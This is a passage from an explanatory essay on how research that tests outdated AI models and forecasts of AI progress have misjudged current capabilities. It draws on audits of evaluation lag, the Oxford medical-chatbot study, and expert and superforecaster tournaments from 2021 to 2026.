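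The scores also support part of the free-tier argument. Kelly and colleagues tested faster, cheaper models alongside the most capable ones. Among 12 selected models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the score for being right every time ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent, yet each of the 12 got at least one right answer in 98.5 percent or more of the families. Two people using different models could therefore have very different experiences with the same easy question, and both could post honest videos about it. But the faster models in the test are not necessarily the ones that companies give away, so these scores can't show how much worse free chatbots are.

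Most of the remaining mistakes are in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks ranging from reading text in images to following moving objects. A person who says in December 2026 that chatbots can't be trusted to count the mugs in a picture is describing a current fault, but one who says that chatbots can't do arithmetic is probably remembering an older model.

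## Outdated models in published research, 2023–2026

Someone who reads the research instead of watching viral clips can still be judging old systems. Researchers test a particular model, spend months on writing and peer review, and then often summarise the results as a finding about "AI". A careful reader may then misjudge current models through ignorance rather than anchoring, because the evidence is about older ones. Much of the problem comes from evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it.

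### One experiment, from test to headline

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants said what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

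The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

The University of Oxford team ran the experiment between August and October 2024, when GPT-4o was a few months old. They submitted the paper in May 2025. Nature Medicine accepted it that October and published it in February 2026, when GPT-4o was almost 21 months old.

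The paper's abstract names all three models, but the headlines did not. In the University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, said that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". On their web page, Bean and colleagues wrote that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", although their test was from 2024. In March, Malaysia's The Star ran a New York Times story under the headline *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). In July, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cited the experiment as a test of "three frontier LLMs". A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date, and GPT-4o was by then more than two years old.

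Some journalists were more careful. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* named the models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* repeated technology columnist Kevin Roose's objection that the result came from only three models, and added that ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2.

Roose's objection is good reason to doubt that the figures apply to current chatbots, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Much of the trouble was in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but people often failed to include it in their final answer. More medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix this, though a model that asked better questions might. Bean and colleagues expected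 newer models to do better on medical tests but said it was unclear whether real users would benefit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with real users and a newer model.

### How far behind the tested models are

The Oxford team at least began with a recent model. To find out how common that is, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large index of academic work for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. The September 2026 version of their audit, *Frontier Lag*, covers 18,574 papers that tested LLMs in fields including medicine, law, education and coding. They used an LLM to extract the details from each paper and checked the results against a sample they had coded themselves.

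They measured each model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into one number. Epoch uses item response theory, as the researchers did in the trivia experiment, to estimate test difficulty and model ability together, so models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

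For each paper, the gap is

gap = F − T

F is the score of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their test, and T is the score of the best model they tested. For anyone who tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet just after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, T was at least 20 points lower than F.

The audit could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper was behind by ten months' progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers were moving to better models, but only about two thirds as fast as the best models were improving.

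These figures depend on a guess about when the tests were run. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with available full text gave test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a full year before publication, and rose to 14.84 if they assumed the day of publication. The higher figure is roughly how far behind the models were when the papers came out.

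The 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score required no guessing. Their median gap was only 3.52 points, and at least a quarter weren't behind at all. But these papers may not be typical. Medical researchers stated their dates much more often than coding researchers, and papers with available full texts were more likely to come from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller. The audit provides good evidence that the typical paper tested a model behind the frontier, but much weaker evidence of how far behind.

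The audit also had to guess which model was tested in papers that mention only "ChatGPT", without a version. It assumes GPT-3.5, which overstates the gap if the researchers used something better. Assuming instead that they always used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time would cut the overall median to 2.21 points, but that is too generous, since many people used the free version. Assigning a model by date, as a compromise, gives 9.01. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked 189 of these papers whose full text did name a model. Their assumption had made the gap too large in 119 cases and too small in none, so the audit's median of 10.45 is probably somewhat high.

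Results from old models would mislead fewer people if abstracts identified the model tested. The audit estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or LLMs in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23 percent a year. Sometimes a general conclusion is justified. A team has some basis for writing about LLMs if it tested ten of the best models from different companies, but very little if it tested one cheap model. The audit counts both cases the same way, so 52.5 percent is not the share of abstracts that overreach.

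### Old models, weaker models and missing settings

A test can fall short of the frontier in three ways. Time lag means that a better model came out before the researchers ran their test. Tier lag means that they used a weaker model when the same company had released a stronger one at about the same time, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The third problem is missing settings, since a paper may name a good model without saying whether it could reason at length, search the web or run code.

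Among the papers with tier lag, the stronger model was a median of 12.63 points better. That median depends heavily on one pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which made up about two thirds of the comparisons. The audit counts two models as contemporaries if they came out within 90 days of each other, and its dates for these two are exactly 90 days apart. If it used OpenAI's own launch date for GPT-4, they would be 91 days apart and the median would fall to 8.54.

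Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2 percent reported in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2 percent reported this anywhere in the full text. The unreported settings were not necessarily bad. Some researchers may have turned reasoning on and not thought to mention it, but a reader has no way to know.

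Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls could add up. Suppose nine things affect a model's performance, including its age, its tier, its tools and the wording of the prompt, and a test gets 90 percent of the possible performance from each. If the nine effects are independent, the test captures

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent of what the best model could do with the best settings. At 95 percent each, it captures 63 percent.

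The factors' real effects are not independent. For example, telling a model to think step by step helps one that would otherwise answer immediately, but may do little for one that already reasons at length. A test that omits both the instruction and the reasoning mode may therefore lose less performance than multiplying the two effects suggests. The audit also describes the nine factors as ceilings, with only the lowest limiting performance. In that case, nine ceilings at 90 percent would leave performance at 90 percent. Most tasks probably fall between these extremes, and nobody can calculate where.

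The audit's worked example starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and applies nine downgrades to reach 9.9 percent. Only three of the downgrades come from direct measurements on that test, and each of those also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates. The example makes a large loss plausible but can't show how much any real paper lost.

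### Medical trials and their discontinued models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif measured the evaluation lag in calendar time in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could calculate the lag for 5,775 of them. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

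Some of that rise was inevitable. In early 2023, ChatGPT was only a few months old, so no study of it could have had a long lag. And once a company stops updating a model, the lag of new studies on it grows by a quarter every quarter. The researchers calculated that if people had kept studying the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was therefore

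1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent. They were updating, but not enough to stop the lag from growing.

Randomised trials, the best kind of evidence, tested some of the most outdated models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this gap comes from the choice of model, not from trials taking longer. Sixty-two percent of the randomised trials had tested a discontinued family of models, against 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

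That argument is weaker than it looks, because only 22 trials tested a family still in development. The method dates each family by its newest release before publication, even if the researchers tested an earlier one, so a slow trial of such a family can appear up to date. Some of the discontinued models were also current when the trials began. The Oxford researchers chose a model that was three months old, and nearly all of its age at publication came from the time they and the journal took. Poor choices of model probably explain part of the lag in trials, but these data can't separate their effect from that of slow research.

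In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined a much smaller set of 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, although three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had used models between 455 and 722 days old. In 35 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor. Only three studies clearly reported repeating any tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety and coded them alone, so these figures describe only these 40 studies.

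### What a test of an old model is still worth

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that how far a tested model lags behind the frontier doesn't show how wrong a study's conclusions are. They didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. The difference in performance between old and new models can be large. Iacono notes that OpenAI reported 33.2 percent for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 74.9 percent for GPT-5, though the testing set-up also changed. On other tasks, the old model may already have been good enough, or the new one may still fail.

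The age of a result also matters more for some claims than for others. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from "claim currency", his term for how well a conclusion holds after the systems have changed. A ranking of chatbots may be wrong within weeks, but a finding that nurses ignore a chatbot when they are busy could hold for years because it is mostly about nurses. The Oxford result is partly about what the models said and partly about what people told them and remembered, so the part about the models may become outdated sooner.

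The audit tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI used worse models than papers with positive ones, which might explain some of the pessimism in the literature. This hypothesis, which the audit calls valence asymmetry, failed. The negative papers were an estimated 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a margin of error from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Outdated models are as much of a problem for papers that praise AI as for papers that criticise it, so a reader can't dismiss the critical ones by assuming that the researchers chose weak models.

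Retesting with a newer model might improve the results in both groups of papers. Those that found AI useful would then find it more useful, while those that found it useless might have to reverse their conclusions.

An older model can also be the right one to test. A school choosing a free chatbot, or a hospital that has bought a system built on GPT-4o, needs a test of the model it will actually use. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to compare the models tested in each paper with the best affordable model of the time, as well as with the best model at any price. The comparison with affordable models would have partly answered this objection, but they didn't run it because they lacked the historical prices.

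Slow research can still be worth doing despite the delay. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. If independent researchers published only what they could finish before the next release, they would have to give up most trials with real patients, and the companies' own tests would be even harder to challenge.

### Proposed reporting standards

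Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI and suggest that journals reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, whether the claim is about the frontier or only about a particular kind of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The test date isn't among the three, which is strange given how much of their own audit depends on guessing it. A separate document accompanying the checklist does make the date compulsory, and they acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two versions.

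Under CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, researchers should already state the version of the algorithm. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail in only half of the randomised trials that named a model, and concluded that nobody could tell exactly what the others had tested. But they searched only titles and abstracts, so some of those trials may give the version in the full text. They also suggest designing trials that let researchers replace the model partway through. This would keep a trial current but make its result harder to interpret, because patients at the beginning and end would have used different systems.

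Iacono's proposals deal more directly with models released after the test. He wants authors to say how up to date their claim needs to be, describe the model and its settings in full, and add a note when a journal accepts the paper listing any important releases since the test. For claims that a new model could easily overturn, authors would choose a small set of cases in advance, repeat them on a successor, publish the new results beside the original ones, and say what would prompt another update. He also recommends writing that a named model achieved a score on a given date, rather than that "LLMs achieve" it.

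Most of these rules would only help readers notice that a result is old. Repeating some of the tests would also help show whether it still holds, and this need not be expensive. The Oxford team collected 600 responses for each model and paid participants £2.25 for up to two scenarios. Researchers would need roughly 150 responses from users of a new model and 150 from users of an old one to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 34 to 50 percent in how often people named a relevant condition. They could reuse Llama 3 as the old model, because Meta released it for anyone to download. At the original rate, the participants would cost less than £400.

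## Forecasts of AI progress and their errors, 2021–2026

A forecast of what AI will do by a certain date is much easier to check than a general opinion that chatbots are overrated. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions). The forecasters usually expected too little progress, though some expected too much.

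### Competition mathematics, 2021–2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began collecting forecasts in August 2021 and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He offered prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. One was MATH, a set of math competition problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. But on the day the 2022 forecasts came due, Google reported that its Minerva model had scored 50.3 percent.

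Models also scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, when forecasters had expected 57.1. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence intervals. But on a test of recognising pictures altered to fool the model, models scored 66.6 percent, below the forecast of 70.4.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. The MATH record reached 69.6 percent in June 2023, within Hypermind's range and slightly lower than Steinhardt had expected. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give about 74.

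In 2022, Steinhardt believed that AI experts underestimated progress even more than these forecasters did. A year later, he found that experts who made formal forecasts had done better than generalists. His earlier impression came from casual conversations, and he suspected that effort and a small financial incentive had improved the formal forecasts. If so, that is some evidence against anchoring as the cause of the underestimates, because paying Tversky and Kahneman's participants for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. But the experts who agreed to make formal forecasts may have known more than other experts.

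### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 169 experts and superforecasters. Most of it concerned threats to humanity, including extinction from AI, but it also included questions that the institute could score within a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first 38 results. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the main AI questions.

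| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

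They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the real figure was 0.01 million. If they had a general habit of predicting too little change, they would have underestimated progress on these technologies too. The domain experts were further off on both, predicting $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes.

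Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, so assuming little change worked well for most of the tournament but badly for the questions about AI.

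### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute publicly launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute has asked the panel for forecasts roughly every month. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined in August 2025, compares his forecasts with those of the panel, superforecasters and the public in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

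One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted that the best score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average for each group. Models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

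Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Models reached that level in April. Forecasters were closer on the share of work tasks that people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. They predicted 4 percent, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Most were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

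Todd's scoring probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. In October, a forecast for December 2026 can already be too low if models have passed it, but it can't yet be called too high, because models could reach it in the remaining two months. Early scoring therefore finds underestimates first. A forecast of 32 percent when the result was 94 is a large error either way, but this bias is a reason to wait before calculating an average error.

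### The forecasts for 2025

Another group had done much better on FrontierMath. Starting in December 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results. The last column of the table shows the change the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual change, so 100 percent is a perfect forecast.

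| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
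| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 661% |

If the participants had started from the current value and adjusted too little, every figure in the last column would be below 100 percent. Two are above it, and two others are very close to it. At least this group, then, could forecast several benchmarks well a year in advance. Its members were unusually enthusiastic about AI, so we can't tell from their results how most people would have done.

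The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record score from 2 to 24 percent. According to Epoch, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10 percent above it. The overall median therefore combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. Epoch's reviewer had also expected a score clearly above 50 percent and thought 75 percent was reasonable, and attributes part of that mistake to reading too much into o3.

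The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and forecasters who explained their predictions gave two main reasons. Some judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The second group misjudged what companies would publish, so their low forecasts aren't evidence that they underrated the models.

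Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers in a post on Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and badly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. The conventional view is that people make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

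### Experts, company leaders and other optimists

Todd says superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18.

The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't mean company leaders reason better than superforecasters. The leaders can see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to train next. They also choose which predictions to make in public, whereas panel members all answer the same questions. Their companies benefit when people expect rapid progress, which is a reason to check the leaders' predictions but not to assume they are false.

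Experts were most wrong about research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions whose answers are known and having new ideas.

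Some bold forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives rapidly. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, about a scenario he wrote in August 2021. He expected that by 2025 developers would gain more from letting models work for longer, in groups that checked one another's answers, than from making them bigger. He reached this forecast by asking what somebody could obviously do next with the language models of 2021. He also predicted far more AI propaganda than he thinks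 has appeared, and expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. Collier chose to interview him partly because so much of the scenario came true, so his success is weak evidence of how well people who write such scenarios usually do.

The State of AI Report is a better check on this because it publishes predictions every year and grades all of them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It attributes the misses mostly to timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early. The report grades its own predictions and favors unusual events, so its score can't be compared directly with the panel's. But it predicted change too soon in a good number of cases.

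### Extending the FrontierMath line

A forecast can depend heavily on how the forecaster extends a trend. At the end of 2025, the FrontierMath record was 40.7 percent, up from 2 percent in late 2024. Someone forecasting the record for the end of September 2026 would have predicted 40.7 percent if they assumed no change, or about 70 percent if they assumed the score would keep rising at the same pace.

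Another method uses log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of problems solved. A straight line in log-odds never goes above 100 percent, and it treats a rise from 2 to 4 percent as much larger than a rise from 50 to 52. The score of 2 percent becomes −3.89, and 40.7 percent becomes −0.38, a rise of about 3.52 in a year. Adding three quarters of that gives

L = −0.38 + 0.75 × 3.52 = 2.26

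which converts back to about 91 percent. The actual score was 94.

Nobody made this prediction in advance. The line also passes through only two points, and its forecast depends heavily on the choice of the first. OpenAI announced o3 before the end of December 2024, so 2 percent was already out of date by the start of 2025. Starting the line from the 24 percent that OpenAI measured for o3 gives about 55 percent for September 2026, and starting from the 18.7 percent that Epoch measured gives about 61 percent. A careful person could have defended 55, 61 or 91 percent from the same record.

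The scores seem to come from the same set of problems. FrontierMath originally had three tiers of difficulty, and Epoch added a harder fourth in the summer of 2025. The figures of 2 and 40.7 percent are for the original three. Todd gives the 94 percent without naming the tiers, but his figure for the end of 2025 is 40 percent, which matches the 40.7 percent for the original three.

Cotra used the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict a score of about 80 to 85 percent on the original tiers by the end of 2026. Models had passed that by September, so her forecast was a little low, but it was far closer than Todd's from the previous August. In the same post, she wrote that AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, released that November, suggest she was wrong.

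The example also shows why a low forecast is weak evidence of anchoring. Under the earlier formula, someone who started from 40.7 percent, had evidence supporting 91 percent, and moved 0.4 of the way would forecast 40.7 + 0.4 × 50.3, or about 61 percent. Someone who drew a line from Epoch's score for o3 would have reached the same number without anchoring.

### Looking for the anchor

The clearest suggestion of anchoring comes from a comment on Steinhardt's review by someone who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament. The participant recalled that Hypermind had displayed the current scores, and suspected that this had anchored ignorant forecasters downwards. This would closely resemble Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, with a benchmark score instead of a wheel of fortune. But nobody compared forecasters who saw the score with forecasters who didn't, and a current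 score, unlike the wheel's random number, is useful information. The participant also remembered that the site had limited how wide a range people could enter.

The AI Digest's revenue question provides a similar example. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct figure instead of $16 billion. The old number therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Cotra at first thought she had misread the question, then realised that she had multiplied the figure it gave. Her starting point was out of date, like that of a reader misled by evaluation lag in published research, and correcting it would have improved her forecast.

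If old chatbots had led forecasters to expect slower progress, the forecasters might have mentioned those chatbots' failures in their explanations. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes at length the reasons written by teams in the 2022 tournament. The teams that expected slow progress often mentioned failed predictions, such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but not ELIZA, Siri or any other disappointing chatbot. Their most similar argument was that earlier machine-learning methods had brought dramatic gains and then reached their limits. One team also cited critics who thought that even the best systems at the time were too specialised.

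Teams cited old models more often to support the other side of the argument. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar quotes a team that gave a reason to expect further surprises: GPT-3 could do simple sums, though nobody had programmed it to. These extracts are useful but limited evidence, because the teams were summarising long discussions about advanced AI and catastrophes, and people influenced by an old chatbot may not know it or mention it.

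The cautious teams said they trusted base rates, meaning how often similar predictions had come true in the past. They noted that people had been predicting human-level AI for about 75 years and had usually been too optimistic. Open Philanthropy describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which also found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. This record was real evidence, but it happened to mislead people who relied on it in 2022.

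One team described the disagreement as a choice between projecting from the last year or two and taking the long view. Each side could accuse the other of anchoring, either on a few impressive models or on decades of disappointment. Another forecaster in the tournament cited newer evidence, Steinhardt's MATH result, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Forecasters can also know the trend but doubt that it will last. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) blames "exponential blindness" for repeated underestimates. Its example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint arguing that growth in the length of tasks AI could do was about to level off. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. The timing was unlucky for the researchers, but it is sensible to ask whether growth is about to slow, since all such growth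 slows eventually.

Misjudging fast growth can be a form of anchoring. A forecaster who looks at a year of rising scores and adds a bit more may be making much the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's students when they multiplied in a hurry. Todd admits to a version of this mistake, saying he hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, going from 10 to 20 percent takes no longer than going from 2 to 4.

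Todd's other explanation is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier trend, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. Anchoring with k = 0.5 would also put a forecast halfway between an old trend and a new one, but halfway was reasonable if the two trends were equally likely. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

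Some apparent errors come from how the questions were written. The forecasting rules for MATH banned calculators. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3 percent, compared with the official record of 69.6 percent, so the size of an error could depend on whether tools were allowed. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave at least even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by about 2072. The first question defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something that would transform the economy as much. A single median is a poor measure of what a group expects when its answers can differ this much between questions.

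Real surprises explain some of the remaining errors. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters put only a 5 percent chance on the 2024 MATH record being above 55 percent. Minerva had just reached 50.3 percent, but Steinhardt thinks their forecasts didn't take it into account, perhaps because some people had run out of time. Their forecasts were much higher by the final stage. Before Minerva, outsiders had little reason to expect such a jump, and a forecast of 12.7 percent may have been close to what the evidence supported. In the formula for anchoring, E is the estimate that the evidence supported at the time. Using the score that models later achieved instead would make every forecast that turned out too low look anchored.

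### A superforecaster reconsiders

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and competes in forecasting tournaments, changed his mind about AI's ability to forecast. In "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", a post published on 31 July 2025, he argued that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

That fitted evidence from the same month. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives an 80 percent chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. The best models scored better than the general crowd of forecasters but significantly worse than a group of superforecasters.

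In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (22 August 2026), de Neufville wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. He had doubted that AI would match human forecasters partly because language models seemed poor at producing new insights at the edge of human knowledge, but he dropped that reason because they had since solved important open mathematics problems. He noted that some old faults had also gone, such as failing to count the r's in "strawberry" or to make probabilities add up to 100 percent. He cited the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. He also cited the Metaculus Cup, where AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August.

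He had also changed his view of forecasting. He used to think that people's experience of living in the world gave them an advantage in judgment. He now thought that they often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long, while an AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, an agent read Amharic election results in documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

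De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of these agents, so he has a reason to praise them. But he didn't claim that they had overtaken people. He called the tournament results more like exhibition matches than strict tests, and listed remaining faults, including overconfidence and mistakes with probability. Others in the field disagreed about how close the contest was. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that superforecasters still led the overall table, and that the questions resolved so far favoured AI because they were mostly short-term and rich in data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best AI would match the top human forecasters in about six months, and reported that a few superforecasters were no longer confident of beating it.

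Like Hofstadter in 2023, de Neufville gave up a published opinion when better systems appeared, though he wrote that the old opinion was "probably true at the time". He checked whether the agents still failed at the things they used to get wrong. Someone anchored to the older agents might have admitted that they had improved but still expected the same failures.

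## Beliefs about capability and attitudes to AI risk

Someone who thinks of AI as a slightly better ELIZA has little reason to fear what it may become. This reverse ELIZA effect could matter for policy if it is common, because voters who underrate AI would see no need to prepare for dangerous versions of it. People who read a mind into a chatbot, as in the ELIZA effect, may instead trust it with decisions it handles badly or fear intentions it doesn't have.

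A person's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe combines two judgments:

risk = c × h

Here c is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and h is the chance that it then causes one. Suppose Ann thinks AI will probably never amount to much, so her c is 10 percent, but she thinks a powerful AI would be very dangerous, so her h is 50 percent. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, c times h, is 5 percent. Ben has a c of 90 percent and an h of 5 percent, which gives 4.5 percent. He thinks AI is far more likely to become powerful than Ann does, yet he worries slightly less. But if Ann adopted Ben's c and kept her own h, her estimate would rise to 45 percent. So underrating AI can make a person complacent even if the people who rate AI highest aren't the most worried.

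Research on AI literacy suggests that beliefs about AI's capability and attitudes towards it are not related in a simple way. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually more open to using it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. The researchers' summary for The Next Web (2025) explains that this effect was strongest for tasks people associate with human qualities, such as counselling, and reversed for tasks such as analysing test results. Seeing AI as magical is close to the ELIZA effect and could well lead to misplaced trust. Yet the people who knew less were keener to use AI even though they also tended to rate it as less capable and find it a bit scarier.

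### The capability quiz

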